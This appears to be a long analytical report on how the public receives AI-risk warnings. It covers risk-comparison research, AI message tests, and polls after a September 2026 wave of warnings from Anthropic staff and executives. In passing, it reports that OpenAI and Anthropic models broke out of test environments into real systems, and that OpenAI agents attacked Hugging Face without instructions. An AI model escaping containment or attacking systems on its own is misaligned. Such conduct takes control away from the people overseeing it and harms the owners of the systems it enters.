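Marc Andreessen avoided appearing to trade lives for other goods by writing that slowing AI down "will cost lives". This put lives on his side of the argument and left his opponents defending only caution. The research on taboo trade-offs suggests that this works with people who don't ask about the victims he left out, but it shouldn't work with people who do.

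Gamble claims probably come next. By describing its work as "a calculated bet", Anthropic tells the public that it knows about the danger and is going ahead, which puts it in roughly the position of a car maker whose risk analysis has reached a jury. A large p(doom) might also act as an anchor, as the value of life did for Viscusi's jurors, so a company that admits a 10% risk could attract more anger than one that mentions no figure. But the people making the bet would die too if they lost it, which Ford's managers could not say about the Pinto. A researcher who gives a high p(doom) after resigning isn't making a gamble claim and should escape most of the penalty.

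Priority claims weigh one group of victims against another, so they should offend people less than claims that weigh victims against money. The ventilator results suggest that they are still risky if the speaker says who should wait. The 2023 extinction statement didn't say who should wait. It also concerned a danger to everyone, and its signatories may have gained a little of the trust that people give to impartial leaders.

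Saying that one harm is more serious than another should damage a speaker's reputation the least, because taken literally it sacrifices nobody. But Geoffrey Hinton's experience on CNN shows how easily listeners read more into such a comparison. He ranked Timnit Gebru's concerns below his own in passing, and the story of Robert suggests that people think worse of someone who chooses easily between two sacred things than of someone who finds the choice hard. If so, Hinton's reputation would have suffered less if he had sounded troubled by the comparison.

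The order of acceptance claims and gamble claims is the least certain part of this ranking, and the whole ranking depends on the audience. Bostyn and colleagues' results suggest that an audience that already wants faster AI could trust Altman more after his remark.

Researchers could test the predictions cheaply. They would show several thousand people a statement by an invented AI expert. The expert would either make one of the four claims or warn about a danger without comparing it to anything. Some participants would be told that she worked for an AI company, and others that she worked for a university. All of them would then say how much they trusted her advice on an unrelated subject and give their own view of the trade-off. If the acceptance claim reduced trust in the company expert no more than the plain warning did, the evidence from hospitals and car makers would be a poor guide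 to how people judge AI experts.

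## Which comparisons and messages about risk are well received

Advice on comparing risks without angering people long predates the debate about AI. In the 1980s the American chemical industry's trade association commissioned a manual to help plant managers explain their emissions to the neighbours. The manual, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), asks readers to imagine running a chemical plant in the small town of Evanston. A risk assessment estimates that the plant's emissions will cause 0.007 extra cancers among 3,500 people. Few people can tell whether that is a lot, so the manager looks for something to compare it with.

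### The 1988 ranking and its tests

In the chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, the three writers sorted the manager's options into five ranks.

| Rank | Kinds of comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at another time, against a safety standard, or as other people estimate it |
| 2 | Acting against not acting, one solution against another, or the same risk in another place |
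| 3 | Average risk against peak risk, or one cause's share of all cases of a disease |
| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, neighbours' risk against workers' risk, or other risks from the same plant or causes of the same disease |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks, such as emissions against lightning or driving |

A comparison ranked lower the more the speaker seemed to have already decided which risks the listeners should accept. The classic mistake was for a plant manager to tell people at a public meeting that driving there was more dangerous than living near the plant. A neighbour chose to drive and can slow down, but she didn't choose the plant. She may also take the manager to mean that anyone who drives has lost the right to complain.

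By these standards, comparing deaths caused by robotaxis with deaths caused by human drivers should be fairly well received, because both are ways of making the same journey. Sam Altman's remark about accepting "bad things" for AI's benefits belongs in the fourth rank. Covello and colleagues advised managers to explain benefits separately from risks, since people generally prefer to weigh the two themselves. Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of discrimination with a machine takeover is close to the fifth rank. The ranking applies only loosely to these cases, though, because Covello and colleagues mostly had in mind a company trying to reassure people about a small risk it had created.

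The manual's writers based their ranking on experience, and it failed its first test. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four diverse groups to judge 14 example statements by the manual's writers. They found no correlation between the groups' ratings and the predicted order. Two of the manual's writers and a colleague took the result well in their reply, *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990). They concluded that communicators should test their messages. They were most surprised that people rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly favourably. They suspected the wording helped, because the manager said he only wanted to put the risk in context and did not argue that it was acceptable. They expected such comparisons to do worse in a town that was already angry.

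In *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, Johnson (2003) tested whether conflict changes which risk comparisons work best. More than 200 New Jersey residents read either the original story, in which a friend who runs a distant plant asks for advice, or a new one about a dispute over a local plant with an unfamiliar manager. Neither group ranked the comparisons in the predicted order, and individual rankings varied so widely that Johnson doubted any single ranking could be right.

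Sandman has conceded part of this. In a 2001 note on the manual, he wrote that later research had not borne out all its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by the warning against the worst comparisons, especially when people are outraged. A little evidence supports him. *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson 2003), a summary of several studies for New Jersey's environment department, reports that members of two focus groups, only 22 people in all, disliked comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving. But Johnson noted anecdotal signs that people are more forgiving of a comparison on paper than in a meeting, and someone who reads about an angry town isn't necessarily angry. Many people who heard about Altman's remark were angry, so the questionnaires may make comparisons look safer than they are.

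Saying that a risk is acceptable also did less damage than experts had feared. Johnson (2004), in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, had 303 New Jersey residents rate a factory manager's comparisons. Some versions ended, "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." That sentence did not lower the ratings. Readers who never saw it were just as likely to think that the manager was trying to persuade them to accept the risk. Leaving it out therefore gained him nothing, and the same may be true for a speaker who ranks AI harms without stating a conclusion. However, among people who read the sentence, those who read it in a story about a dispute found the factory's risk less acceptable than those who read about a calm town.

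A comparison can also lose its effect once someone rebuts it. Slovic and colleagues asked 117 people to act as jurors in a case about asbestos in a school, and told all of them that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million pupils. Of those told nothing more, 54% found the asbestos company guilty. A second group also saw a table in which peanut butter caused 11 deaths per million and diet drinks 170, and only 30% of them found the company guilty. A third group saw the table and then read an expert's objection that accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, especially when children have no choice about it. In that group 52% found the company guilty, nearly the same share as in the group that never saw the table.

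Johnson repeated the experiment with older participants and found similar but smaller shifts. He added a version in which the company's expert raised the likely criticisms himself and argued against them, and the critic's reply then had little or no effect. All these effects were small compared with the influence of people's existing beliefs about risk, such as the belief that any contact with a carcinogen eventually causes cancer.

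### Hazard and outrage

According to Sandman, small numbers fail to calm people because "risk" has two parts. Hazard is the technical part, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Outrage is people's reaction to everything else, including whether they can trust the people in charge and whether those people share control with the community. Sandman (1991) held in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* that the public responds more to outrage than to hazard, and that both are "legitimate and important". He was not calling the public irrational, since it is reasonable to care who imposed a danger and whether they were honest about it.

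*Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) describes experiments that used invented newspaper stories. In the clearest one, 156 New Jersey residents read about leaking barrels of waste. In one story, an official answers questions and hands out a list of the chemicals. In the other, he refuses to name them because local people "probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and they go home furious. In both stories he gives the same assurance about safety. Readers rated the danger at 2.65 out of 6 in the first story and 4.96 in the second.

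The information about risk was not quite identical in the two stories, though the researchers treat it as if it were. An official who withholds the names of chemicals may have something to hide, so readers of the second story had some reason to expect worse. An earlier, subtler version with 86 readers, who could look back at the text, produced only a small difference that might have been due to chance. In a later experiment with about 600 adults, the chemical spill was 100,000 times more serious in some stories than in others. Sandman reports that people's judgments of how serious the spill was still depended more on the agency's relationship with its neighbours than on the size of the spill. That relationship did not change what people said they would do.

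Sandman's distinction between hazard and outrage helps explain why people who disagree about AI harms often talk past each other. The expected-loss argument for putting extinction first is entirely about hazard. Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker mostly object to things Sandman counts as outrage, such as who imposes the harms and who gets a say, so a higher estimate of expected deaths doesn't answer their objections. Sandman also thought that companies usually can't reduce outrage much until they change their own organisations, which would limit how much Altman could gain by choosing his words better.

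### Tests of messages about AI

Those experiments concern factories, asbestos and chemical spills. Researchers and campaigners have since tested messages about AI, though mostly one theme at a time.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 American adults over two days in October 2025. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Participants answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages, so they saw each message about three times. On average, messages about jobs were rated most compelling, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

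This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales did not. But it produces only relative rankings, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages, or none, had moved people to sign a petition. The result therefore can't show that talk of extinction puts people off. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could greatly affect the theme's score. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

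The four authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They had already argued for messages about jobs and children, based on an earlier Seismic survey, and they say the test validates that view. However, they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves, so they probably didn't welcome the finding that their main worry was the hardest to sell. Their abstract overstates the case a little by putting existential risk last "across all demographics", because it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They suggest it did poorly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to imagine a danger without precedent, but admit that they haven't tested these explanations on AI.

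Jobs were the best-received theme, but people in focus groups who worried a great deal about their jobs rarely connected that worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A study at Harvard seems to show the opposite. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk there on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% between anonymous polls taken before and after the event.

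People chose among seven ranges, and the median answer rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. But the average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people in the analysis did not change their answer. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show a pattern.

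The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the analysis. Respondents were also asked to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Soares both spoke at the event and co-wrote the study, so some people may have felt that they ought to agree with him. The study did not check whether the answers held a month later.

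The two results are still compatible, because Trippenbach and colleagues tested which of several one-line messages people found most compelling, while Kestin and Soares measured what people believed after an hour of argument. Belief doesn't reliably lead to action. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without prioritizing AI, only about 2% both thought it likely and prioritized AI. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI must therefore have had some other reason.

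The subject of a message about AI seems to matter more than its wording. Critics have long complained that describing AI systems as if they had minds distorts the public's view of them, perhaps by shifting blame from companies to machines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 Americans read neutral articles that described either how AI models "think and make the decisions they do" or "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on whom readers held responsible for harm, or on their fears of losing control. Another 97 people read warnings about AI's dangers, and their views changed substantially. However, those warnings covered both catastrophe and major harms to society, so it is unclear which of the two had the effect.

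Praise for AI's benefits gets a lukewarm response. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested statements by public figures and found American voters evenly divided on Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a "moral obligation", with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. One of the two most popular statements accused AI of working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". Andreessen's statement did not ask anyone to accept a harm, so the poll shows how people respond to praise for AI's benefits, but not to the claim that those benefits justify its harms.

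The closest thing to a test of several harms together comes from Engagious, a message-testing firm. In July and August 2026, it ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions to messages on AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a three-step story that appealed to all four groups. The story starts with current problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves to emerging problems, using the Hugging Face hack as the example, and ends with catastrophe.

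Focus groups are small, and approval on a dial is weak evidence of how people will vote. The story also presents the harms chronologically without ranking them by importance, so it tests whether people will listen to both, but not how they react when a speaker ranks one above the other.

### One claim in four wordings

Suppose a television interviewer asks a researcher who works on catastrophic risk about a man whom the police jailed after a false face match. The researcher believes that extinction would be far worse. She could answer in at least four ways.

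| Wording | What she says |
|---|---|
| Ranking | "Wrongful arrests are bad, but AI wiping out humanity is a far more serious danger." |
| Both | "Faulty AI is already putting innocent people in jail. Now companies are losing control of their own systems, and a later one could kill us all." |
| Acceptance | "We may have to accept some wrongful arrests for now, because preventing extinction has to come first." |
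| Acknowledgement first | "He lost weeks of his life, and the police should compensate him and stop using that software until somebody has tested it. I work on a different danger, that AI could kill everyone, and I think that would be worse still." |

The four wordings differ in meaning as well as style. In the acceptance wording she adds that the arrests may continue, which doesn't follow from her belief about extinction. In the "both" wording she leaves out her ranking, and the interviewer may well ask for it.

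If she only ranks the two harms, calm readers probably won't mind much, judging by how Roth's and Johnson's participants rated comparisons of unrelated risks. They may still infer that she wants them to put up with wrongful arrests, as Johnson's readers inferred a motive the manager hadn't stated. The results from the asbestos jurors suggest that any persuasive effect would fade once another guest objected. But the factory managers were playing down risks of their own, whereas she plays down someone else's misfortune to raise an alarm. The old experiments didn't test that or how the jailed man's family would take it.

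Mentioning both harms has the most direct support from AI research, because it follows the order of the story Engagious recommends. Starting with the arrest also makes sense if it is as hard to persuade people about extinction alone as Trippenbach and colleagues found. Neither result shows that listeners who accept the arrest example go on to worry about extinction, and they might remember only the part they already believed.

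Studies conflict on how people react to someone who calls a risk acceptable. Johnson's readers did not punish a manager for saying that his factory's risks should be acceptable, but in the pandemic study leaders who endorsed sacrificing some people for others lost a good deal of trust. The pandemic study is the better guide here because the factory's risk was tiny and spread over a whole town, while the researcher is talking about innocent people in jail. She does avoid a taboo trade-off, because she weighs their freedom against other people's lives. How much that would help her is unknown, as is whether an audience already frightened of extinction would trust her more for making the comparison.

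The older research favours acknowledging the man's injury first. Covello and colleagues told managers who had to use a weak comparison to admit its limits beforehand, and Johnson found that raising criticisms early weakened their effect. The expert in Johnson's study argued against the criticisms, though, while the researcher concedes hers, and a concession might work differently. Hinton's later, more careful comparison in Rolling Stone took a somewhat similar form, but nobody measured how readers responded to it.

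Johnson's participants most liked a promise to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk. He advised officials to make such a promise only if they meant it and could keep it. The researcher doesn't run the police force, so she can't promise that it will stop using the software, but she could name any facial recognition bill she has supported.

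## How the public received the warnings of September 2026

Within five days in September 2026, a researcher leaving Anthropic, a colleague who stayed and the company's chief executive each warned the public about AI in his own words. People who test messages choose the wording and ask for reactions minutes later, but polling firms had to measure the response to whichever of these warnings people had happened to hear. The polls are good evidence of how a mass audience takes a warning from people who build AI, but they are easy to misread.

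### From a resignation to a call to slow down

Unease had been growing inside the companies. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and senior figures at OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* ("AI will kill all humans"), the signatories thought that society might need the option of more time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems.

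Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people who build AI sincerely fear it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, though he gave no probability. He hoped American companies would agree to pace their work, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

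Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's, at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times also prints his follow-up, in which he called the risk from present models low and said he feared a future system produced by AI improving itself.

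Press coverage soon took the 10% figure out of context. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* joked that the odds were slightly lower than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the American football playoffs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* attributed the estimate to the researcher who had resigned, which makes it look like a departing employee's grievance. The estimate was Hubinger's, and many people were most disturbed that he still worked at Anthropic.

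On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He was persuaded because AI was speeding up the development of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) describes his plan, in which outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and governments would then seek a worldwide arrangement, perhaps with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him.

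### One fear, several totals

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. A further 22% saw a very small risk or none.

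Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a higher figure. In its survey of 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But in the poll for The Argument that Jain described, which ended three months before Coxon resigned, only 27% thought extinction was likely. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey from August 2023 in which about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

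| Poll | People questioned | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Destruction "almost certain" | 17% |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a "significant" risk | 37% |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
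| YouGov, August 2023 | Registered voters | AI "could someday" be a threat | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |

A larger share of people express worry when the answer commits them to less. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk is a little over 10% would probably tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely, since 10% is far below even odds. She might tell Politico that the risk was significant, because a 10% chance of everyone dying is not small. She would surely tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned. An editor could accurately report her as worried or unworried, depending on which answer they used.

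Offering a middle answer probably raised Politico's total as well. People who have never thought about a subject often choose a middle option when offered one, and "moderate" was the most popular of the three risk levels. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, is too strong, because a person who sees a moderate risk may not be terrified.

The share of people who want to halt AI development also depends on the options a poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing, because AI was already "good enough", and continuing, because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, 48% chose pausing and 31% chose continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026),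 based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also reports that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it. The public's preference is thus closer to Amodei's plan than to a ban.

People were also more worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Most respondents to the CBS survey worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger share worried that people would use it to do harm. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Quinnipiac asked this less than three weeks after Coxon's posts, when rogue AI was getting heavy news coverage.

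### Why no before-and-after effect emerges

The difference between The Argument's 27% and Politico's 63% doesn't measure the effect of the warnings, because the two polls used different questions, and one covered registered voters while the other covered all adults. The warnings may still have changed many minds.

PJ Media's conservative commentary *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) makes a worse comparison, setting Politico's 63% beside a December 2025 poll in which Americans split about evenly over data centres and calling the result "quite a sea change". Someone can oppose a data centre because of the noise and never think about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats data centres and extinction as separate sources of opposition to AI, which seems right.

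Questions that pollsters repeated are a better guide, and the answers barely changed. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53%. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but a single poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise may be chance.

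Neither question was about extinction, so the warnings could have raised fear of extinction without changing people's overall opinion of AI. People who think AI will make their own lives worse are usually thinking of jobs or schools. The best evidence would come from a pollster asking similar samples the same extinction question in August and late September. Even then, the Hugging Face attack and the approaching midterm elections would also have been affecting opinion.

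Americans were also cautious about AI before anyone at Anthropic resigned. In the survey behind Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The only other option in the survey was to develop it quickly and accept mistakes along the way, which few people would choose. Still, Amodei is unlikely to have given the public the idea of slowing down.

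In October there was no sign of a lasting surge in public concern about the pace of AI. An AP-NORC poll, reported on 8 October in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question from 9 to 11 May, 71% said AI was moving too fast. The lower October figure doesn't show that concern had fallen, because different organisations ran the polls.

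The partisan divide over AI may have widened. In 2023, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to think that AI could threaten humanity. In late May 2026, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. By AP-NORC's October poll, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing too fast. Donald Trump had dismissed the fears as a "hoax" in the week after Amodei's essay, and some of his supporters may have followed him. That is a guess, though, because the three polls worded their questions differently, which could account for the apparent trend. Republicans seem to have remained worried, since 60% of Trump's voters in Politico's figures saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's.

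All these figures measure how concerned people are about AI, not how it ranks against other issues. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll had put AI among their top two issues. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which about half a percent named AI or advancing technology as the single most important problem. Wording again explains part of the gap, since people asked for two issues can name one they would leave out if asked for only one.

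In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but people follow plenty of news that doesn't affect how they vote. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks that opinion can shift fast once a theoretical danger becomes real, and he compares AI to abortion. Before the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, it was hard to tell from polls how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans. If he is right, a resignation and an essay were unlikely to make AI a top issue, but a serious accident might do so within days.

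### Why this warning reached people

Experts had warned of extinction many times before, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Coxon's warning reached the public in September partly because the AI safety community was ready. Its members had been amazed and frustrated when the summer's agent hacks passed almost unnoticed, and they were eager to talk to journalists when a newsworthy resignation came along.

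The other difference was the revelation that many executives have a high p(doom), meaning they see a real chance of disaster, and keep racing to build superintelligence anyway. That is harder for readers to dismiss than a forecast about machines.

The public's reaction fits how jurors respond when they learn that a car maker analysed a danger and sold the car anyway. The risk was hardly a secret, however, since Amodei and Musk had already put figures on it. It was news only to people who had not been following the subject, which would be most people if AI ranks as low among their worries as polls suggest. Coxon's resignation probably helped them believe the warnings, because he had given up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, and people tend to believe speakers who make sacrifices for what they say.

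One episode can't separate these explanations. The idea that AI could kill everyone is also much easier to explain on television than a hack.

### Marketing, a campaign or a distraction

Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt and said that executives generally tone down their fears in public. But in Politico's poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were trying to make their products look powerful or important, while about half thought the leaders meant it. Landymore calls the doubters "a loud minority", but a quarter of American adults is tens of millions of people. The two answers also overlap somewhat, because an executive can believe a warning and welcome its effect on sales.

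Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology made the best case against the charge that the warnings were marketing. He argued that they could hurt the companies, since politicians were already using them to demand hearings and pauses while Anthropic and OpenAI needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. If this was marketing, he wrote, it was "a massive failure". But he also thought the whistleblowers could benefit from speaking out, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. These rewards give individuals a motive the companies lack, though they don't make the warnings false.

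The companies' plans to sell shares are mixed evidence on whether the warnings were sincere or advertising. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Delaying a listing would be an expensive way to advertise, but outsiders can't tell whether safety was the real reason. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slowdown, was still preparing its own listing.

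Writers on the right suspected a campaign. PJ Media's columnist called the whole affair an "anti-AI information operation" and a moral panic, and accused Musk of seeking rules that would hold back his competitors. He also mocked the industry for telling people that its product might end humanity and then asking for their trust. The first two charges are hard to reconcile, because an operation needs somebody to run it and a panic spreads by itself. The suspicion that rivals might gain from acting together is more serious. Kommersant notes that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, they could appear to be colluding and break American antitrust law.

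The warnings came so close together that they looked planned. Coxon posted on a Tuesday, Amodei published a long essay that Saturday, and Altman agreed within hours. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon resigned, also accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Narayanan and Kapoor understand why people inferred coordination but don't think there was any. An anxious community whose members mostly agree with each other will sound coordinated when reporters call them. Company leaders had coordinated openly to some extent, though, by signing their joint statement in July. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

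Gary Marcus was more generous to Coxon than the critics on the left who saw the warnings as a scare. According to Talking Points Memo, he thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus complained that constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse.

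A writer at Talking Points Memo thought extinction was a poor way to look at the dangers of AI, because every other danger seems minor beside it. He suggested considering instead a rogue system that seized the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locked everyone else out. People can picture that and ask engineers how likely it is.

The polls give little support to this complaint as it applies to the public. Quinnipiac's respondents still worried more about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in that poll, named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his top concern and then brought up the *Terminator* films. The complaint may still hold for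 Congress or the newspapers, which have less room than an individual to consider both concerns at once.

### Executives who warn and carry on

Most Americans did not trust the executives despite their candour. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 24% had some or a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

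Yet about half of Politico's sample thought the leaders were sincere. If the two polls' samples were alike, roughly a quarter of Americans or more must believe that AI leaders mean what they say about extinction but distrust them anyway. People can consistently hold both views because honesty is only one part of trust.

The warnings may not have caused the distrust. Before September, Gallup (2026) reported that most Americans had little or no trust in businesses' use of AI and that trust had declined. Executives who had said nothing about extinction might have scored just as badly.

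In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity but only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw that risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them were undecided. Others presumably thought the benefits were worth the risk, which is roughly what the executives say.

Amodei defended building AI on the grounds that refusing to do so would also harm people, either by depriving them of its benefits or by leaving the technology to authoritarian governments, though he thought building too fast was reckless. He mentioned his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and his own early cancer, which would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He argued that Anthropic had looked for a middle way by showing that a careful company could succeed and so pushing its rivals to compete on safety.

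Coxon had answered a version of this argument before Amodei published it. He accepted that people at Anthropic understood the stakes, and said they kept going because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called the result "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He wrote that anyone who tries to solve alignment at racing speed should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.

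They disagree mainly about what would happen if Anthropic dropped out. If less careful companies would then build the same systems at the same speed, staying in the race does some good. If Anthropic's models push the others to go faster, its presence may do more harm than its caution prevents. Amodei partly concedes this in his essay, where he wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that the time had come for companies to slow down together. He explained that he had not joined the 2023 call for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people much. Critics who had signed it might reply that a pause is easier to arrange before hundreds of billions of dollars depend on continued development.

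The argument about authoritarian rivals has limited appeal to the public. Slightly under half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China was highly important. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% prioritized safe and responsible development, while 23% prioritized staying ahead of other countries. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports a similar result from Quinnipiac, in which 81% chose safety and 14% chose leading in innovation. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told AP that she couldn't understand the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

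Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, so that they could report incidents and examine how it trains its models. This was his one offer that didn't depend on China or on his rivals. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Altman promising that OpenAI would do the same. Listeners who think the executives are honest but don't trust them to police themselves have reason to care more about what those evaluators may publish than about anyone's p(doom).

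## Whether one speaker's words change the standing of a whole community

Reputation spillover is a change in how people see a whole group because of what one member says or does. The speaker need not be a member if listeners think he is one, as in Dario Amodei's case. Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. After he called for a slowdown in September 2026, many of his opponents attacked the movement along with him.

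One speaker's words can change a listener's view of a whole group only if the listener knows the group exists, connects the speaker with it, and takes the words as typical of its members. Suppose 2% of adults know about a group, half of them connect a certain speaker with it, and half of those take his words as typical. Then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5% of adults, may change their view of the group. These figures are illustrative, but researchers have measured the share of adults who know about effective altruism.

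### Who has heard of effective altruism

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The survey asked people who claimed at least a basic understanding of effective altruism to explain it. Based on a generous reading of their answers, 1–2% of adults knew what it was, and on a strict reading fewer than 1% did. By comparison, 63% had heard of Doctors Without Borders. Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, whom most effective altruists would know, were recognised about as often as an invented name.

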